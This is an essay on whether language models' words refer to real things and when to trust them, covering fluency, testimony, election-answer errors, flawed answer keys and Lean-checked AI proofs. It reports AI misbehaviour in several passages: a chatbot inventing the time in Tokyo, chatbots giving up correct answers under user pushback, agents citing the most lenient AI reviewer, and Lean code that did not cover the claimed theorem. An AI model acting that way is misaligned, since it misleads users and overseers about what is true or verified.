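A traveller who reads on a screen that Kōrakuen is in Okayama can ask whether the words are about a real garden, since the program that produced them has never seen one, and whether to believe them. The first question concerns grounding, which is whatever connects words or internal states to the things in the world they are about. Answering it doesn't settle the second, because a system's words may refer to real things without deserving trust, and people may be able to learn from them even if they don't refer to anything.

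### The octopus and the bear

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese words, never to the things those words refer to.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, raised the same worry about language models. They distinguish form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks or sounds, from meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Their best-known argument is a story:

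1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the messages before it.
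4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B did after similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.
5. A bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and that a sensitive enough test would reveal this. When they described the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

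Current chatbots give sensible advice about bear attacks, which weakens the prediction about tests but doesn't settle the question of meaning. The octopus had seen only two people's messages, whereas a chatbot's training text includes many guides to surviving bear attacks. Bender and Koller could still say that the reader supplies the meaning. But if meaning requires an intention to communicate, and a model has none, then the model's words have no meaning however well it answers. In that case the octopus example adds little, because the argument rests on the definition of meaning.

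*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. But a pupil in Okayama who has never been abroad also learns this fact from sentences. A sceptic can answer that the pupil has at least seen other cities. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the researchers thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

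### Borrowed names and webs of words

Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), reply that a speaker can refer to a thing without having met it. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano. It does so because of the name's history, which goes back through other people's use of it to Peano. The words in a model's training text have such histories too.

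Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, added that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the earlier speakers used it for. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet is not referring to Napoleon when they call the pet. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement to argue against Mandelkern and Linzen, since a model may have no intentions.

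Millière and Buckner describe two answers to the objection that language models lack the intention needed to refer to things. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because engineers build models to continue the patterns in human text. Jessica Pepp argues that the intention isn't needed, since people can refer involuntarily and names can pass from speaker to speaker by mechanical repetition. Both answers are plausible for existing names. They are less convincing when a model coins a name, such as one for part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters, because there is no earlier use to inherit.

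Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that a history of use may connect the word "Paris" to a city but does not explain how a model tells Paris, France from Paris, Texas. In Rhee's account, the model can distinguish them because training turns traces of human practice in text into numerical relations. This gives models at most a derivative kind of reference.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill put less weight on reference and argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People can't point at a prime number, but they can explain it in terms of division and whole numbers. Text contains many such relations, so a model can learn them.

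There is evidence that models learn some of this structure. After seeing a few colour words paired with the numerical codes that screens use, GPT-3 could produce good codes for other colour words. But a pattern of relations can fit more than one thing. If you swapped "left" and "right" throughout a description of a room, the new description would fit the room's mirror image as well as the original fitted the room. Something other than the relations has to determine which room a description is about.

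### What training for accuracy might add

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, propose two further requirements. An internal state must carry information about a thing, and it must have acquired the function of carrying that information through learning or selection. As in Dretske's account, the function makes error possible. Some cells in the brain's visual system evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

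Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because of what others have told them.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for matching its text, whether or not that text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière look to the later training on people's rankings of the model's replies. If the raters reward truthful replies, success depends on the facts, such as where Kōrakuen is. Internal states that help the model succeed then acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and a false answer becomes a misrepresentation.

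Adding cameras alone would not have the same effect. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine training a model to predict recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. The model's words would be richly linked to sights and movements, but its task would still be prediction.

Raters can reward only what seems true to them, so the states might instead acquire the function of tracking raters' opinions. The argument is stronger if raters consult an atlas before they judge. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that the relevant kind of grounding is a link to things in the world, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

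### Wrong about something real

Even if this argument succeeds, a model can still be inaccurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a prey animal may often register a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack. Its alarm is still about predators. Likewise, Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him. A sentence has to be about something in order to be false. "Kōrakuen is in Osaka" is false because "Kōrakuen" refers to a garden that is somewhere else.

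Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", a laboratory with a calibrated instrument and a model that, working only from text, produces a number typical of such reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and would be true in the same circumstances. But if the laboratory's figure were wrong, its reference standards and later checks could reveal the error, whereas the model has no contact with the sample. A reader therefore needs to know how the sentence was produced to decide whether to believe it.

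### When good writing was evidence

Readers often don't know how a sentence came about, so they judge by how well it reads. Probability theory shows when this is reasonable. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent answer is true is

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / P(fluent)

As an invented example, suppose people and a language model each write 1,000 answers, and 700 in each set are true. Of the people's answers, 80% of the true ones are fluent but only 40% of the false ones are, while 95% of the model's answers are fluent whether they are true or false.

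| Source | Fluent and true | Fluent and false | Share of fluent answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 560 | 120 | 82% |
| Language model | 665 | 285 | 70% |

When a person's answer is fluent, a reader can raise the probability that it is true from 70% to 82%. The model writes better than the people do, but fluency is equally common in its true and false answers, so it is no evidence of truth and the probability stays at 70%.

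Fluency helped readers judge human writing because the same things tended to produce both good prose and true statements. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, note that fluent speech usually goes with familiarity, honesty and communication skill. Someone who has practised tax law for years can explain it easily, while someone who is bluffing is more likely to get the terms wrong. People also rely on confidence when judging what to believe. In a mock trial, jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In later research, people believed a very confident eyewitness over a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience.

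These cues were never fully reliable, as Plato's complaint about skilled speakers in the law courts shows. With a language model, the connection between fluency and knowledge largely disappears, because the model can write as smoothly about a birthday missing from its training text as about one that appears there.

The wording may still contain some evidence, as it did with Mason and Anand's small models. But a reader can find such a pattern only by comparing answers with the facts.

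Even a well-calibrated model can mislead through its wording. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", readers won't know that 15 are likely to be wrong.

### The charge of bullshit

Harry Frankfurt gave the word "bullshit" a technical meaning in *On Bullshit* (2005). A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only what impression a statement makes, not whether it is true, and may be right by accident. In 2024 Michael Hicks and colleagues argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense.

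DeVilling blames training on human ratings. Raters tend to prefer full, confident replies to admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to sound well informed. When a user asked one commercial model for the time in Tokyo, it replied that it was 3:47 PM. When the user questioned this, the model apologised and admitted that it had no access to the time.

DeVilling defines bullshit by what training rewards. If training rewards the impression that statements make and not the evidence for them, the output is bullshit, even though there is no bullshitter. Whether a model's output is bullshit therefore depends on what the ratings actually reward. This definition avoids the objection that a program cannot be indifferent to truth because indifference is an attitude and a model may have no attitudes.

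DeVilling holds that the ratings do not encode truth, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for grounding relies on raters who reward truthful answers. Training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts only if truth affects the reward, in which case the model is not indifferent to truth in DeVilling's sense. Whether truth affects the reward probably varies with the subject. Raters will notice if a model gets the capital of France wrong, but they may well miss an invented study of mitochondria. The charge of indifference is therefore most convincing on obscure subjects, where readers are also least able to check the answers.

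Probes that separate true statements from false ones using a network's internal activations do not refute the charge that language models are bullshitters, because a bullshitter may know the facts. Some models decline more questions when a wrong answer carries a larger penalty. This is stronger evidence against the charge, because their output then depends, at least partly, on how likely they are to be right.

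### Plausibility in place of judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more concerned with how fluent answers affect readers. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine returned a list of documents for users to compare, whereas a chatbot combines its sources into a single answer, which may hide any disagreement between them. They consider this harmful even if the answer is correct, because nobody has weighed the evidence.

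Quattrociocchi and colleagues support the warning by comparing people with language models at seven stages of judgement. For example, people start from perception and models from text, and people have goals and understand causes where models have statistical associations. Some of these contrasts are overstated. They write that models cannot monitor their own uncertainty at all and must always produce an answer. A model does have to produce some text, but the text can be "I don't know", and some models decline many questions.

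Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object to the comparison, which sets a person with colleagues, instruments and institutions against a model stripped of everything people connect to it. People also mistake correlations for causes and are overconfident, and they rely on written records, repeated experiments and critics to correct their errors. A telescope perceives nothing, but astronomers learn from it because they have procedures for using it and checking the results.

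Cabitza and Colombo describe two clinicians who use the same model. One just asks it a question. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. This clinician must also verify and sign each claim before it enters a patient's record. The model is no more capable in the second case, but a mistake is more likely to be noticed.

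Quattrociocchi and colleagues had called such additions "partial mitigations" that might even make matters worse by making the output more convincing. Part of this disagreement is about how people behave. The system works as intended if the second clinician reads the guideline, but if signing becomes routine, the guideline passages only make the summary look better supported than it is. Cabitza and Colombo themselves warn against citations that merely decorate an answer.

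### Learning from a speaker that may believe nothing

People get much of their knowledge from testimony, the philosophers' term for what others tell them. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, gives the example of a new neighbour who mentions that the main road is closed. On one view, which goes back to David Hume, the hearer needs positive reasons to think the neighbour reliable. On a rival view, associated with Thomas Reid, the hearer may believe the neighbour unless there is reason for doubt.

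Several philosophers deny that a machine can take the neighbour's place. Elizabeth Fricker argued in 2025 that AI systems cannot testify, because they do not intend to communicate and cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady hold that a machine's statement can justify a belief only if some person takes responsibility for the statement.

People gain knowledge from instruments that have no beliefs, as when they read the temperature from a good thermometer. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses an older distinction between an informant and a mere source, such as a thermometer. We expect an informant to be honest and well placed to know, but a thermometer only has to be properly calibrated. So a lack of beliefs does not stop a chatbot from giving its readers knowledge, though it may mean that "testimony" is the wrong word for how they get it. Ori Freiman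 suggests calling the result technology-based belief.

Even a human speaker can sometimes pass on knowledge without believing what they say. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge from her. But the teacher has other beliefs, including some about what the textbooks contain, so the example doesn't show that a speaker with no beliefs could pass on knowledge.

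The comparison with a thermometer has limits too. A thermometer's maker can test it over the whole range of the one quantity it measures, but a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject and may be excellent on one and poor on the next. People also argue with chatbots and accept corrections from them, as they would with an informant. This can mislead people, because chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees.

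DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not a credible ordinary testifier on any of the main accounts. Reid's view lets people trust by default, but chatbots are well known for inventing facts, which is a reason for doubt. On either view, then, a careful reader needs evidence of how often a particular chatbot is right about the subject in question.

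### A test on voters' questions

Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools in a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

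The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The chatbot's name was therefore much better evidence of accuracy than the quality of its prose. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted the answer could have registered too late.

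Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran some of the tests through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the developer interface with the web version and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections, so October's rate may be out of date.

A chatbot may also pass on someone else's testimony. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write material for chatbots to repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, warns that an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". A voter who knew the words came from a campaign would discount them, but the chatbot's even tone can hide their source.

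AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a much higher error rate from another test. The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models, whereas only 5.1% of answers across all subjects in the first test contained a clear factual error. The two tests used different questions and models, and perhaps different definitions of an error, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots on elections. Forum AI also found that the models made more mistakes about voting procedures than about candidates. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the real deadline was a week earlier.

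## Evaluating answers without a truth detector

To count a chatbot's mistakes about elections, researchers have to decide what the right answers are. A registration deadline is easy to look up, but many tests use questions that few people can answer. The test makers write a key of the answers they believe are correct, and mark a system right when it agrees with the key. They have no truth detector either, so some of the answers in the key may be false.

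### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them, or 5%. Three imaginary systems would score as follows:

| System | Answers that are really right | Score according to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 95% |
| Makes exactly the key's 50 mistakes | 950 | 100% |
| Makes 50 mistakes on other questions | 950 | 90% |

A system that makes the same mistakes as the answer key scores higher than one that makes no mistakes. This could easily happen, because a model may have learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key, or from a leaked copy of the key.

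Deducting points for wrong answers, as the threshold rule does to discourage guessing, makes errors in the answer key distort scores more. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the faultless system scores 950 − 3 × 50 = 800. It would score 950 if it declined to answer the 50 questions where the key is wrong.

As a system improves, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. Suppose a system loses marks on 50 questions because the key is wrong. If it also gets 400 other questions wrong, it loses marks on 450 questions, and key errors account for one in nine of them. If it gets only 10 others wrong, it loses marks on 60, and key errors account for five in six.

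Physicists ran into this problem in October 2026. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI systems 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution showed that Astra's answer was right.

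This outcome is convincing because Chandra and colleagues had turned formulas into numbers that nobody could easily guess. For example, one problem asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, and the researchers added specific masses so that the answer would be a pair of numbers. Two calculations are unlikely to reach the same long number through different mistakes. The agreement is stronger evidence if the physicist found the error without being guided by Astra's answer.

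The researchers treated both the key and the system as fallible, and adjusted their beliefs about each until those beliefs fitted together, which is how coherentists respond to the problem of the criterion. But they rechecked an answer only when the key and the system disagreed. If a physicist and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again.

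Faulty keys are common in physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent model errors on six widely used tests. They attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the marking, and only 19 to the model. One marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equal expression √6P/18. One question asked for an energy without fixing a convention, so two correct answers could differ by a factor of four.

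These figures probably understate how often models are wrong. On four of the six tests, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong. A faulty answer key makes a good system fail every time, so these questions were more likely than others to have faulty keys. This selection also misses questions where the model and the key make the same mistake. But the physicists did not restrict their review this way on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and they still had to repair 29 of its 50 questions and drop another.

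The corrections changed the scores a great deal. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, though the second average covers only the 116 of 202 questions that Ansari and colleagues kept after removing flawed ones. They also cite an audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

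### What each check takes on trust

Evaluators have several ways to check an answer besides comparing it with a key. Each supports a different conclusion and relies on different assumptions.

| Check | What a good result supports | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | The answer does not depend on the wording | The versions ask the same thing |
| Altering the question | The answer changes when it should | The new right answer |
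| Tracing the source | Somebody else stated the claim | The source is right, current and relevant |
| Independent graders | The verdict does not rest on one grader's slip | The graders do not share mistakes |
| Experiment | The world behaved as the answer predicts | The instruments, and the link between answer and prediction |
| Formal proof checking | The conclusion follows from the axioms | The checker, the axioms and the formal statement |

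Rewording a question is a rough test of safety, meaning whether the system could easily have been wrong. A simpler test is to ask the same question several times. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91% of the corrected HLE-Physics questions at least once in four attempts, but on the questions it solved, about one attempt in seven failed. Counting only the best of four attempts would not show how easily the system could have been wrong on those questions.

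A system's answer is sensitive to the facts if it would have been different had the facts been different. A rough test of this is to alter a question so that the right answer changes. One TheoPhysEval problem takes a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asks for the result in four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the published formulas, which are correct for the original problem, without making the changes needed for four dimensions.

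*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test built on this idea. It has 63 problems that ask the model to derive a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. Five models scored between 49% and 68% on the published results, and between 19% and 74% on the changed conditions when they could not consult sources. The wider spread suggests that some models depend more than others on having seen the original result, although the two sets of problems may also differ in difficulty.

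Altered questions work best when the question supplies the relevant facts. An evaluator can change the number of dimensions in a physics problem, but cannot change which city Kōrakuen is in. Giving the chatbot a false guidebook that places Kōrakuen in Osaka would test only whether it follows the guidebook.

Tracing an answer to its source can expose an invented reference, but a real source may still mislead. The AI Incident Database describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, using the older model GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A source can also be correct but irrelevant. In one problem that Ansari and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol took a minus sign, in three of its four attempts, from a paper that was right about a related but different quantity.

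Adding graders helps only as far as their mistakes are independent. If each of three graders approves a certain kind of wrong answer 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve it one time in 1,000. If their mistakes all come from the same textbook, all three may approve it one time in ten. *PRL-Bench* (2026), another physics test, uses GPT-5 to mark the answers of six models, including its successor GPT-5.4. GPT-5 relies on reference answers and marking rules that people or programs set in advance, so if those contain an error, it can follow them correctly and still give the wrong mark.

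Experiments let researchers check an answer against the world, not just against someone's opinion. Physicists accept Yang–Mills theory, the basis of their account of subatomic particles, because its predictions match the data, although mathematicians have not shown that the theory rests on firm foundations. But experiments test a theory's predictions, and a false theory can make some true ones. Researchers also have to trust their instruments, and many questions, such as who said what in 1641, are hard to test by experiment.

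### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can use a proof to check a conclusion without an answer key or an experiment, but long proofs are hard to check by eye. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees examined it for four years and said they were only 99% sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then organised a project, which ran from 2003 to 2014, to have a computer check the proof.

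Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. It works roughly as follows:

1. An author, who may be a person or an AI system, writes the statement of a theorem and a proof of it in Lean.
2. A large body of software expands the proof into very small logical steps.
3. A much smaller program, called the kernel, checks that these steps follow Lean's rules and prove the statement.

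The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that bugs in the large body of software outside the kernel don't let a false proof through, because the kernel checks whatever that software produces. Trusting a proof also doesn't depend on who wrote it or whether anybody understands it.

If the axioms are sound and the kernel has no bugs, its approval works as a truth detector for formal statements. The kernel never approves a false statement, and people can recognise its approval without already knowing whether the theorem is true. But the approval comes from a computation that anyone can repeat, not from how convincing the statement seems. People must also trust the kernel on ordinary evidence. Programmers have found bugs in it, including one in 2026 that could have let it accept a false proof. They can reduce this risk by checking the proof with several kernels written in different programming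 languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that these are unlikely to have the same bug.

An author can also mislead a careless reader without getting an invalid proof past the kernel. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet. The basic check detects a "sorry" in the proof itself but not in the earlier results that the proof relies on, so the Lean manual recommends listing every assumption behind a theorem. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with those that might deliberately deceive the user. The strictest check it describes uses a program called Comparator. Somebody writes the statement in a trusted file, and Comparator runs the proof through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

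### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI put these methods to a large test on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites the news site Retraction Watch. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

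None of the three had Lean code. We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence because one mistake caused all three withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worried about the majority that Lean had not checked and expected some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

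A manuscript's Lean code may not cover its main result. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the computer had checked all of it.

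### Checking that the statement says what was meant

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author had in mind. Buzzard illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that certain equations have no solutions in positive whole numbers:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

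This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel would therefore reject any attempted proof of it.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, another set of lecture notes, warns about statements with conditions that nothing can satisfy. For instance, "every prime that is both greater than 2 and less than 2 is odd" is a theorem because there are no such primes, and so is the same sentence with "even" in place of "odd".

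People have to find such mistakes by reading. On a forum for Lean users in January 2026, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed someone's attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Skrivan thought the formal statement used in the attempt was wrong and asked whether experts had double-checked it.

OpenAI's own model solved a case of the problem in September 2026, with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is secure, but Lean did not check the argument in the paper, which people would read to understand why the theorem is true.

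In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit raises a related objection to OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem. Woit argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. He objects to how OpenAI described the result, not to the logic of the proof.

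This work is much easier when the statement is short and uses familiar terms. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude in November 2026. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, but the statement is one line and was already in Mathlib, a shared library that experts check carefully. Xataka reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that Comparator and several kernels accepted it.

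In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, the statement is much longer and depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the code proves the theorem from them, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the definitions are right in the way that the kernel guarantees the proof.

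Some mathematicians want more than a guarantee that a result is correct. Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis might never let anyone know that it is true. A reliabilist would answer that Lean is far more reliable than a tired mathematician reading a long proof. Friedman's standard seems better suited to understanding a theorem than to knowing that it is true.

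### Research without a proof checker

AI research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. An experiment can measure how well a new training method works, but somebody still has to compare the measurements with the claims in the write-up.

Many research questions cannot be settled by a single measurement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which AI agents spent up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The attempts scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

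The authors were unusually well informed, because they had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach, as the study's organisers acknowledge. The agents' reviews of their own drafts had raised many of the problems the authors identified, which makes it less likely that the authors were simply prejudiced. When several AI review tools disagreed, though, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports, so extra graders offer little protection if the system under review can choose which of them to rely on.

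### Whether to ask if a system knows

An evaluator could avoid the word "knows" and report only how often a system is right, and on which kinds of question. This is useful because a person deciding whether to check an answer mainly needs the success rate on similar questions, and can use it without settling whether the system has beliefs. It also avoids verdicts about knowledge, which depend heavily on the definition. Fierro and colleagues' tests, for example, gave opposite results on whether one model knew that platypuses are mammals, although its answers were the same.

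Success rates are also easier to correct if the evaluator publishes the result for each question. Ansari and colleagues studied CritPt, a physics test whose official scores come from the company Artificial Analysis. They could not tell how many answers the official grader had wrongly rejected, because the company had not published results for each problem. Separate results also let users choose the questions that best match their own, so the evaluator does not have to solve the generality problem for everyone, although the problem remains.

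The case for asking about knowledge is that a success rate describes only questions already asked. It is a good guide to new questions only if they are similar and the system answers them in much the same way. A system that had memorised the published formulas would have a perfect record on the five-dimensional problem and then fail in four dimensions. Asking whether the system *knows* how to do the calculation gives evaluators a reason to test it in four dimensions too. It also gives them a reason to find out whether a high score comes from ability, from a leaked answer key or from mistakes that the system shares with the people who wrote the key.

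It therefore makes sense to use the idea of knowledge to choose what to test, and success rates to report the results. Even a very good system has gaps, and the verdict "it knows" leaves them out. None of the five systems Chandra and colleagues tested could work back from a curve to the equation that produced it. A physicist would learn this from the results for each problem, but not from the statement that Astra knows theoretical physics.
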